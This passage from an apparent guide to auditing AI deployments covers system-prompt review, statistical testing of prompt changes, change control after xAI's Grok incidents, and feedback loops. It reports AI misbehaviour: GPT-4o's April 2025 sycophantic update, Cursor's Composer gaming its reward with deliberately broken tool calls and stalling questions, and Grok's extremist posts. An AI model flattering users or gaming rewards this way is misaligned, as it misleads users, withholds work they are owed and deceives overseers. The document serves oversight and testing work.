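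That variation makes trends harder to measure. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, an average of 15,049 words changed from one version to the next, compared with 1,319 in Anthropic's published series for its Sonnet models. Some of the growth *AISPA* reports could therefore come from more complete leaks, a problem that a deployer reviewing its own prompt does not have.

### Instructions that fail or conflict

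A model may not follow an instruction even when the review has labelled it correctly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gave 32 models a system prompt that conflicted with the user's request. On average, they obeyed the system prompt 78% to 93% of the time, depending on how it stated the rule. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under many simple rules at once, and with 80 rules, no essay followed them all. A team that adds protective lines to improve its AISPA count may therefore make the model less reliable at following the existing lines.

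Labelling spans separately also misses conflicts between them. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) found that one part of Claude Code's prompt told the model always to use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code changes told it never to use that tool. Each instruction is reasonable by itself. Mason found 21 patterns of interference in the prompt, including four direct contradictions and 13 cases of a rule repeated in slightly different words. Someone could later edit one copy of a repeated rule and forget the others.

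Mason found these patterns by dividing the prompt into 56 blocks and comparing pairs that dealt with the same subject. Filtering out unrelated pairs reduced about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200. Mason estimated that software could have detected 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model. Mason also asked a series of models to read the prompt and note anything interesting, which produced another 116 findings. There is no record that a person checked each one, so they are best treated as leads.

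### Adapting the method

A deployer's first task is to capture everything its product sends to the model, since the file named "system prompt" may be only a small part. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request from a recent version of Claude Code. The system prompt made up 13% of the request and tool descriptions made up 77%. One tool's description was longer than all the instructions outside the tool descriptions, and an auditor who read only the system prompt would have missed its rule about when the model could use that tool.

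The deployer should also drop the exclusion for core logic. The exclusion makes sense when outsiders compare many products, but a company needs to know whether its own main instructions are correct and fair. For the retailer, this means comparing the 30-day returns period with the current policy and deciding whether customers benefit from hearing about the warranty. Dates, links and model names also need checking, because they become outdated even when nobody edits the prompt.

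The eight dimensions may not cover everything that matters in a particular field. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, reviewed a leaked Claude prompt for instructions that could amplify cognitive biases or introduce structural ones. A bank could add a dimension for whether financial advice is suitable, and the retailer could add one for whether prices and refund terms are accurate.

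Two reviewers should label the whole prompt independently before they see any model's suggestions, then calculate kappa and discuss the lines they disagree on. This is practical for the many companies whose prompts are short. A model from a different provider can then look for anything they missed.

Reviewers also need to know why each line is there. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks changes to system prompts, quotes an instruction telling OpenAI's coding agent Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction fits none of the eight dimensions, and a reviewer who doesn't know what prompted it can't judge whether it is safe to delete. Paixão and colleagues traced 496 sets of changes in four open-source coding agents and found that only 48% came with a reason for changing the model's instructions.

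The audit should produce a list of lines to fix, ordered by the harm they could do, rather than a total score, because sixty protective instructions don't make up for one instruction to lie about stock.

### Should the prompt be public?

Lin and colleagues accept that a private prompt can be harder to attack and can protect a company's design work. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 users and found that 72.5% considered security risks a valid argument against publishing system prompts.

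Patsakis and colleagues found that many system prompts told the model not to reveal them, and that most of those prompts had leaked anyway. A deployer should therefore assume that a determined user can obtain the text, and keep passwords and confidential business information out of it.

The case for disclosing system prompts is that users have an interest in knowing whose instructions the model is following. Lin and colleagues cite a survey by Neumann and colleagues as showing that nearly 90% of users demand greater transparency. The survey supports a weaker claim, since 67.9% of participants definitely wanted some transparency and another 21.1% said it depended on the situation. Only 27% preferred to see the full prompt, and 23% preferred a summary.

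A company can publish part of its prompt, as Anthropic does on its *System Prompts* page, which gives the core instructions for the Claude apps. But this can mislead. In the five pairs of published and leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared, safety rules made up an average of 34.5% of the published text but only 8.9% of the leaked text. Most of the difference came from tool instructions, which are less interesting to most users but can affect what the product does with their files and data.

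Another option is confidential review. Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit prompts to independent auditors before release and that the public can see which ones passed. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already make a related commitment to include the system prompt in their reports on each model (Chan 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*). Confidential review works only if the reviewer is free to report bad results. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI to gain significant control over what outside evaluators publish because of concerns about trade secrets.

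Outsiders can also look for hidden instructions without seeing the prompt. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* treats this as a classification problem, in which an auditor questions a chatbot and tries to infer from its answers whether the operator gave it a goal that conflicts with the customer's interests.

Most deployers should probably publish the exact instructions on identity, personal data, recommendations and refusals, and show the full prompt to a reviewer. The retailer has good reason to withhold the details of its fraud checks, which would help people evade them, but no similar reason to withhold the instruction to tell customers that stock is nearly gone. It should delete that instruction if it would be embarrassed to publish it.

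## How are prompt changes tested and approved?

Deleting or rewriting a bad line in a system prompt can make the model behave worse in ways that nobody could predict from the text. A deployer therefore needs a test that compares the old and new versions and a rule about who can release the new one. Anthropic and xAI, which both run products on their own models, have each had to explain publicly how a prompt change went wrong after Anthropic's tests missed the harm and xAI's review did not stop the edit.

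### Small changes of wording

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave language models 100 short questions with a rule that the answer must contain an exact number of words, and changed only the phrasing of the rule. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, obeyed "Answer using exactly N words" 49.5% of the time on average, but "Avoid using any number of words other than N" only 28.9%.

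Negative wording doesn't always make models less likely to follow an instruction. When Zhan and colleagues compared nine models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain version, while moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance by 18.2 percentage points. For a rule about data format, the "avoid" version worked best. The weaker versions were still clear to people. All five annotators agreed that one of them required exactly N words, yet models obeyed it 12.2 points less often than the plain version. A deployer can't rely on a style guide to avoid such effects, so it has to test the wording it intends to use. The study used no system prompt, so the size of the effect may differ in system prompts.

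Models are also sensitive to how users write. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The most damaging of the word-level changes, which included typos and split words, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. The retailer's test questions should therefore include some with customers' own spelling mistakes.

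Earlier research found even larger effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found a gap of up to 76 points between equivalent formats that differed in details such as spacing and capital letters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separated the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

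*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this variation comes from rigid scoring. For example, a program that looks for the letter B will mark "the second option" wrong. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less across paraphrased prompts, even for old models. This objection has little force against Zhan and colleagues, because counting words is the right way to check a rule about word counts. But it does mean that a team whose score falls after a prompt change should read some of the failed answers before blaming the prompt.

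### The length limit in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, calls tools such as file search as it works. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. After several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

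Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, describes how engineers investigating complaints removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than they had used before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name that evaluation or say how many others it ran.

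The first tests missed the drop mainly because they did not include the evaluation that showed it. According to another engineering post by Anthropic, the earliest evaluations for Claude Code covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits. The new line would have improved the results of a concision test. Anthropic also found that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an older prompt might not have revealed the problem. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had, so their everyday use was less likely to alert them to the drop.

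Two other changes confused the diagnosis:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

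Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from Anthropic's engineers, who took more than a week to find it. An auditor who read only the prompt's history would have found the length limit and missed the other two causes. A useful change history also covers model settings and any code that alters what the model receives.

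A customer can also detect such a decline in its own records. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had become less likely to study code before changing it. A deployer that keeps similar logs can look for changes in behaviour that its test set doesn't cover.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will continue removing lines to measure their effects, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that could make the product less capable will also go through a trial period and a gradual release, and more employees will use the public build.

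InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the limit. The user quotes phrases such as "short and concise", which were not part of the removed line, so both accounts could be true. Outsiders can't settle the matter from official documents because the prompts that Anthropic publishes do not include Claude Code's, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. A customer who wants to check has to intercept the requests, as Paixão and colleagues did.

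### Regression tests and ablations

A regression test for a prompt is a fixed set of inputs, each with a way of judging the answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends combining tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias with cases that have failed before. The team reruns the set whenever it changes the model, a prompt template or the method for ranking search results, and after major updates to the documents. *CASPER* (2026) also lists changes to sampling settings, filters and external tools as reasons to rerun it. The wording of the answers can change, but the team checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals and other broken requirements.

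The retailer's test set would include questions about opened headphones and refund deadlines, a customer asking for someone else's order, and a report of a battery fire. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) gives an example of such testing in which a prompt edit removed a policy reminder and the measured rate of policy violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12. The response was to restore the old prompt and add a test for the problem.

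Ordinary software tests are not enough, because they mostly check whether the program runs. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a language-model product that went through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. Tests with simulated customers and longer conversations found that the product had invented features, forgotten earlier messages and made claims without evidence, all of which the ordinary tests had missed. No version that passed needed a rollback later, but the team judged this by the same criteria it had used to approve the versions, so it is weak evidence that customers had no problems.

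An ablation uses the same set of cases to measure what one line of a prompt contributes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as removing one component and repeating the evaluation with everything else held fixed. If a team deletes a line and also upgrades the model before repeating the evaluation, it can't tell which change affected the score.

Even a clean deletion both removes an instruction and shortens the prompt, so a control helps to separate the two effects. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested ten versions of a prompt that differed only in whitespace, and the scores of one small model, Phi-4-mini, changed by between −1.7 and +4.2 points. A two-point change after deleting a real instruction from that prompt might therefore have had nothing to do with the instruction.

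Lines can also interact, as they did in Claude Code. Testing each line of the retailer's eight-line prompt alone takes eight ablations, and testing every pair takes another 28. This is impractical for all the pairs in a long prompt, so it makes sense to start with lines on the same subject. Repeated rules need particular care. If two lines both forbid disclosing other customers' orders, deleting either one may have no effect, and a team could wrongly conclude that it can delete both.

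### How many test cases?

Suppose the retailer's current prompt produces acceptable answers in 70% of cases and a new version would lower this to 67%. The number of cases needed to detect the fall depends on the error rates the retailer accepts. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good and detect a real three-point fall 80% of the time (the test's power). These rates give a multiplier of (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85 in the sample-size formula.

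If each version answers a different random sample of questions, the number of cases per version is:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The two products in brackets measure how much the results vary within each sample. Much of that variation comes from the questions, since one version may happen to receive harder ones.

Giving both versions the same questions removes that source of error. Only the cases where one version passes and the other fails now matter. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the formula for this paired design. If the results differ in 9% of cases, it gives:

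*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 780

The saving depends on how often the results differ. The retailer should estimate this rate from a small pilot, because it would need about 1,740 cases if the results differed 20% of the time. Kotawala found a typical saving of only about half when comparing different models on public leaderboards, but two versions of a prompt on the same model will often agree more than two different models do.

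Suppose the retailer runs both versions on 780 cases and gets these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old version passes** | 499 | 47 |
| **Old version fails** | 23 | 211 |

The old version passed 546 cases (70.0%) and the new one 522 (66.9%). McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for such data, uses only the 47 cases that got worse and the 23 that got better:

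χ² = (47 − 23)² / (47 + 23) ≈ 8.2

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the fall is probably real. The 95% confidence interval for its size is about 1 to 5 points. Analysing the same results as two independent samples would have given a margin of error of 4.6 points either way, and the retailer might have dismissed the fall as chance.

Smaller test sets can detect only larger falls. With 100 paired cases and the same 9% disagreement, a team has 80% power only for a fall of about eight points. "No significant difference" in such a test does not show that the new prompt is safe. It is better to set the largest acceptable fall in advance, say two points, and release the new version only if the confidence interval rules out a larger fall.

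Related questions also make a test set look larger than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the margin of error. If the retailer writes 78 questions and rephrases each one ten ways, the resulting 780 cases are not independent.

Running more evaluations makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Before deciding, the team can rerun the failed test on fresh cases. One confirmed case of a serious failure, such as revealing a customer's address, should be enough to stop a release, whatever the average score.

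### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some cases will change from pass to fail even if nobody has edited the prompt. The retailer can measure this by running the old version twice. If those two runs disagree on 7% of cases, most of the 9% disagreement between the old and new versions could be chance.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions reduces it.

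Agents need more repeats because a small early difference can change the steps they take later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 recorded attempts at a set of software-repair tasks. The score from a single run of the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for the same tasks, which found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. A 3% drop like the one in Claude Code could therefore be noise if it came from one run, but the Claude Code result is more convincing because the drop appeared in two models.

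Some teams try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. It also may not remove all the randomness, since the software-repair scores still varied at a temperature of zero. The test should use the same temperature as the live product.

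The computers that run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing an agent's computing power moved its score on one benchmark by six points. A team should therefore rerun the old prompt alongside the new one, on the same machines, instead of comparing the new score with one from an earlier test.

### When a model grades the answers

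Software can check whether an answer has fewer than 120 words or gives the correct refund deadline. Many teams use another language model to judge qualities such as helpfulness, but the wording of that model's prompt can also affect the results.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge prompts with the same meaning by having each judge compare pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times per question. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the same answer under both prompts for eight of the ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and both models are old, but the result is reason enough to check a judge before trusting it. Model judges have been found to reduce prompt sensitivity, but *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge may also add some of its own, so a team has to measure how much.

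The retailer can do this by having people grade perhaps 200 of the same answers and calculating kappa. It should oversample cases where the two versions got different results, because those decide the comparison, and report agreement on them separately. The judge should again grade blind, and if it compares two answers side by side, it should see each pair in both orders. The retailer also has to keep the judge's model and prompt fixed. If either changes, the new judge must regrade the old version's answers, or a change in the judge could be mistaken for a change in the product.

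### Who can change a prompt?

Even good tests don't help if someone can edit the live prompt without running them. This happened at least once, and probably twice, at Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI did not try to stop Grok from revealing its prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

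At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The bot began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how this was possible or why nobody there noticed at first.

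xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic and other extremist messages. According to The Decoder, xAI said that an outdated instruction had accidentally been included in the system prompt and led the bot to copy the tone of posts on X. The company took Grok offline for a time and removed the instruction, which included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that text in xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand, and did not find it. Gruber (2025) described publishing the prompts as xAI's main argument for trusting the company after May,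 and concluded that it did not publish them all.

xAI kept the promise to publish only in part. Later in July it changed Grok 4's prompt to stop the model from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) found that change on GitHub. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described xAI as regularly releasing its full prompts in November. By the following spring, publication seems to have lapsed. In April 2026, Willison, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated listing, showed that the last update to xAI's files was six months old.

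There is less evidence about the other two promises. The July incident shows that the extra checks either did not cover the outdated instruction or failed to stop it. xAI has not published records that would show which.

The three incidents call for different controls. In February, requiring a second person to approve every change would have been enough, provided the employee followed the rule. A review process already existed in May, so the software that releases prompts needed to reject any change without a recorded approval. The July failure calls for automatically comparing the text in use with the last approved version, because old text can return without anyone deciding to restore it.

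### The published template and the text that runs

Even an up-to-date public prompt may differ from what the model receives. The files on xAI's GitHub page are templates written in Jinja, a language that lets software fill in blanks and include or omit text each time it produces a prompt. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese repost of the files, shows that the Grok 3 template includes the line about web search unless the "disable_search" setting is on. The "enable_memory" setting adds instructions about remembering earlier conversations. These two settings alone give four possible prompts, and someone reading the template can't tell which one a particular user got.

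An approved template can therefore produce a prompt that nobody has read, for example when an empty field leaves a sentence incomplete. The retailer should test each combination of settings its customers use. It should also log the final text of a sample of requests and check that the approved template and recorded settings reproduce it exactly.

Even a matching prompt doesn't determine all of a product's behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or a filter could have caused this, so both need the same control as the prompt.

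### A change procedure

Suppose the retailer wants to delete the instruction to tell customers who are cancelling that stock is nearly gone. A short procedure is enough:

1. Save the change as a new version. The version includes the full template, the exact model, the sampling settings, the tool descriptions and the filters, so that someone can reproduce the whole product later.

2. Name an owner, who is responsible for the prompt after the release as well as before it. Several teams may contribute lines, but one person has to know how they fit together.

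3. Write down the reason and the expected effect. Here the reason is that the claim may be false, and the retailer expects more customers to complete their cancellations. If the sales team later asks why cancellations rose, the record will stop someone from "fixing" the problem by restoring the line.

4. Run the regression tests on the old and new versions together. The owner adds cases about cancellation, and sets the acceptable limits before seeing any results. As with fine-tuning, some cases should stay hidden from the person making the change.

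5. Have a second person approve the change. The approver reads the difference between the versions and the failed cases, and the release software refuses any version without that approval. An auditor can test this control by trying to release a harmless change without approval on a copy of the system, and by listing every account that can bypass it.

6. Release the new version to a small share of customers first. If 5% of 10,000 daily conversations use it, the retailer gets 500 a day. Different customers use each version, so this is a comparison of independent samples. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% would take seven or eight days, if the retailer grades 500 conversations a day from each version. A one-day trial can still reveal a severe fault.

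7. Keep the previous version ready and practise returning to it. The owner decides in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as one confirmed leak of another customer's order. A rollback restores the model and settings along with the prompt, because the old text may work badly with a newer model.

In an emergency, when there may be no time for the usual testing and approval, the retailer can let one employee on duty return to an approved version immediately, but not write new text. Someone else reviews the decision the next day. This would allow a quick response to an incident like the one in May without giving anyone the power to cause one. The records of approvals and releases also need protection, since a person who can alter the prompt may also be able to alter these records.

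Small edits can go through a shorter set of tests, but shouldn't skip testing. The line Anthropic removed from Claude Code, for example, was only two sentences long.

Before approving a new rule, the second person should also ask whether it belongs in the prompt. A model can break a rule in its prompt, and the models that Zhan and colleagues tested broke even a plainly worded rule about length half the time. If the retailer never wants its chatbot to refund more than $100 without a human's approval, the refund software should enforce that limit. The prompt can still mention the limit so that the chatbot explains it correctly to customers.

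## How can learning from users make a product worse?

A product that learns from its users can change without anyone choosing or even describing the new behaviour, whereas a system prompt normally changes because someone edits it. If the retailer trains its chatbot on the answers customers rate well, the chatbot will give more answers like them. Customers may have liked those answers because they were correct, or only because they said what customers wanted to hear. An auditor therefore has to map the feedback loops and work out what behaviour each one encourages.

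### Five loops

A deployer may run several of these at once:

| Loop | What it changes | Speed | Who is likely to notice a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on ratings** | The model's weights | Weeks or months | Testers before a release, or the public after it |
| **Reinforcement learning on implied signals**, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit | The model's weights | Hours | Engineers who track the model's behaviour |
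| **Prompt edits after complaints** | The instructions for every user | Minutes to days | Staff, if they rerun the regression tests |
| **Stored user memory** | The answers one user gets | The next conversation | Perhaps nobody, since each user sees only their own answers |
| **Model outputs saved in the knowledge base** | Answers to anyone who asks a related question | The next update of the search index | An employee who already knows the right answer |

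Companies update their models at different speeds. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Cursor, which makes a code editor, can replace one of its models every five hours.

The last two loops are easy to overlook because they involve no training. Suppose a customer wrongly tells the retailer's assistant that a pair of headphones is waterproof, and the assistant stores this as a fact about the purchase. Later answers may build on the mistake, and averages across accounts won't show it because it affects only one. An auditor can look for such faults by sending the same question from an account with a stored history and from an empty one, then checking whether the history justifies any difference in the answers.

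Errors spread further once they enter the knowledge base. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the returns period is 60 days, the customer clicks thumbs-up, and the retailer's software turns well-rated chats into help articles. The chatbot can then find the 60-day rule in the company's documents, and a test that compares answers with those documents will pass the wrong answer. The index should mark machine-written text, and before the chatbot can use an article, an employee should trace it to a policy that a person approved.

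Restoring an earlier model fixes neither problem, because the stored memories and saved articles remain. The retailer needs a record of which model version wrote each one, so it can find and delete the ones from a faulty version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or praised them when they needed correction. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, which OpenAI acknowledged could be dangerous for people who relied on it emotionally or had mental health problems.

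After fine-tuning such an update, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

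An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the totals are:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training then favours honesty. If the primary signal's weight is 60%, the totals are 0.68 for honesty and 0.72 for flattery, so training favours flattery. The switch happens when the weight falls below two thirds. Lowering the weight from 80% to 72% would still leave training favouring honesty, but a second change of the same size would bring it to 64%, and training would favour flattery. A team that tested each change separately, starting from 80%, would approve both.

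Before release, the update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline tests** | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good results, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| **Expert testers** | How the model behaved in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| **Safety tests** | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no result for this update |
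| **A/B test** | Ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, among a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |

A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, provided the most persuasive evidence for the update. That evidence should have counted for less because OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its A/B tests count the same kind of clicks. A model trained to please users ought to do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the good result was hardly independent confirmation.

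The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not listed it among the things they should check, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people vaguely sensed that something was wrong. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

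The problem was already publicly known at the time. The Decoder (2025) reported on 26 April that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised the update's personality but admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

After two days of watching early usage, OpenAI concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults in the service. A deployer that trains on feedback needs to be ready both to change the prompt and to restore an earlier model, because a prompt change is fast but leaves the faulty weights in place.

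The company then promised to treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight in its decisions.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had announced little about the April update because it expected the effect to be small. It was still announcing small updates a year later, when it reported a change in GPT-5.5 Instant's writing style in its *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026. Outsiders can't tell from such notes whether a tester's doubts would now stop a release.

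In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret the advice they received, but it will help less with people who enjoy flattery for months, because their satisfaction may stay high. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

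### Cursor's two loops

OpenAI had weeks to examine each update. Cursor has built loops that leave a few hours.

The earlier one improves Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach the model when to suggest nothing. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

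0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%, so the model earns the most reward by making no suggestion when its estimate of *p* is lower. Cursor can set any other threshold *t* by giving a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the company measured both over the same amount of use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer. The model was supposed to receive no reward for making no suggestion, and it learned to use that option, so the loop seems to have worked well.

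In 2026 Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, calling tools to read files or run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current model, and the company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, which it uses to adjust the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if there is no significant regression.

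The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best with data from the model being trained. Users are then reacting to things the model currently does. Data from older versions would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Learning from real users also means that Cursor does not have to simulate them, which is harder than simulating a computer.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures probably also overlap with the reactions that the training rewarded, which was also the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test.

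Releasing a new version every five hours makes slow decline harder to detect. If each of the week's 33 releases made answers worse by 0.2 percentage points, a test with 780 cases, like the retailer's, would have almost no chance of detecting any single drop, but the total decline would be 6.6 points. An auditor should therefore compare the latest version with a fixed older one, perhaps from a month earlier, as well as with the version just before it.

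### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

In the first case, Composer learned to issue broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor's system originally discarded examples with invalid calls.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, and that success earns +1 and failure −1. The average reward is:

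0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken call earns 0 because the system discards it, so the model scores higher on average by breaking the call than by trying. With these rewards, the same is true of any task where the chance of success is below 50%. The model can learn to break calls even if training never rewards a broken call. Honest attempts at hard tasks lose points on average, so training makes them less likely and makes whatever the model does instead more likely.

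The statistics can improve as the product gets worse. Suppose users bring 100 tasks, of which 50 are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and 50 are hard, with a 30% chance:

| | Honest attempts at every task | Broken calls on the hard tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Tasks completed** | 60 | 45 |
| **Tasks left in the training data** | 100 | 50 |
| **Success rate in that data** | 60% | 90% |
| **Average reward in that data** | +0.2 | +0.8 |

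Users would get 15 fewer finished tasks, but a manager who looked only at the training data would see the best results so far. Cursor fixed the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. The penalty has to be large enough that a broken call scores worse than a real attempt. If a real attempt averages −0.4, a penalty of −1 is large enough, but −0.2 is not.

Composer's second trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This trick was harder to deal with because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it could not simply penalise questions. But the reward never made another question a worse choice than an edit, and without a change the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor's engineers saw the problem in their monitoring and changed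 the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

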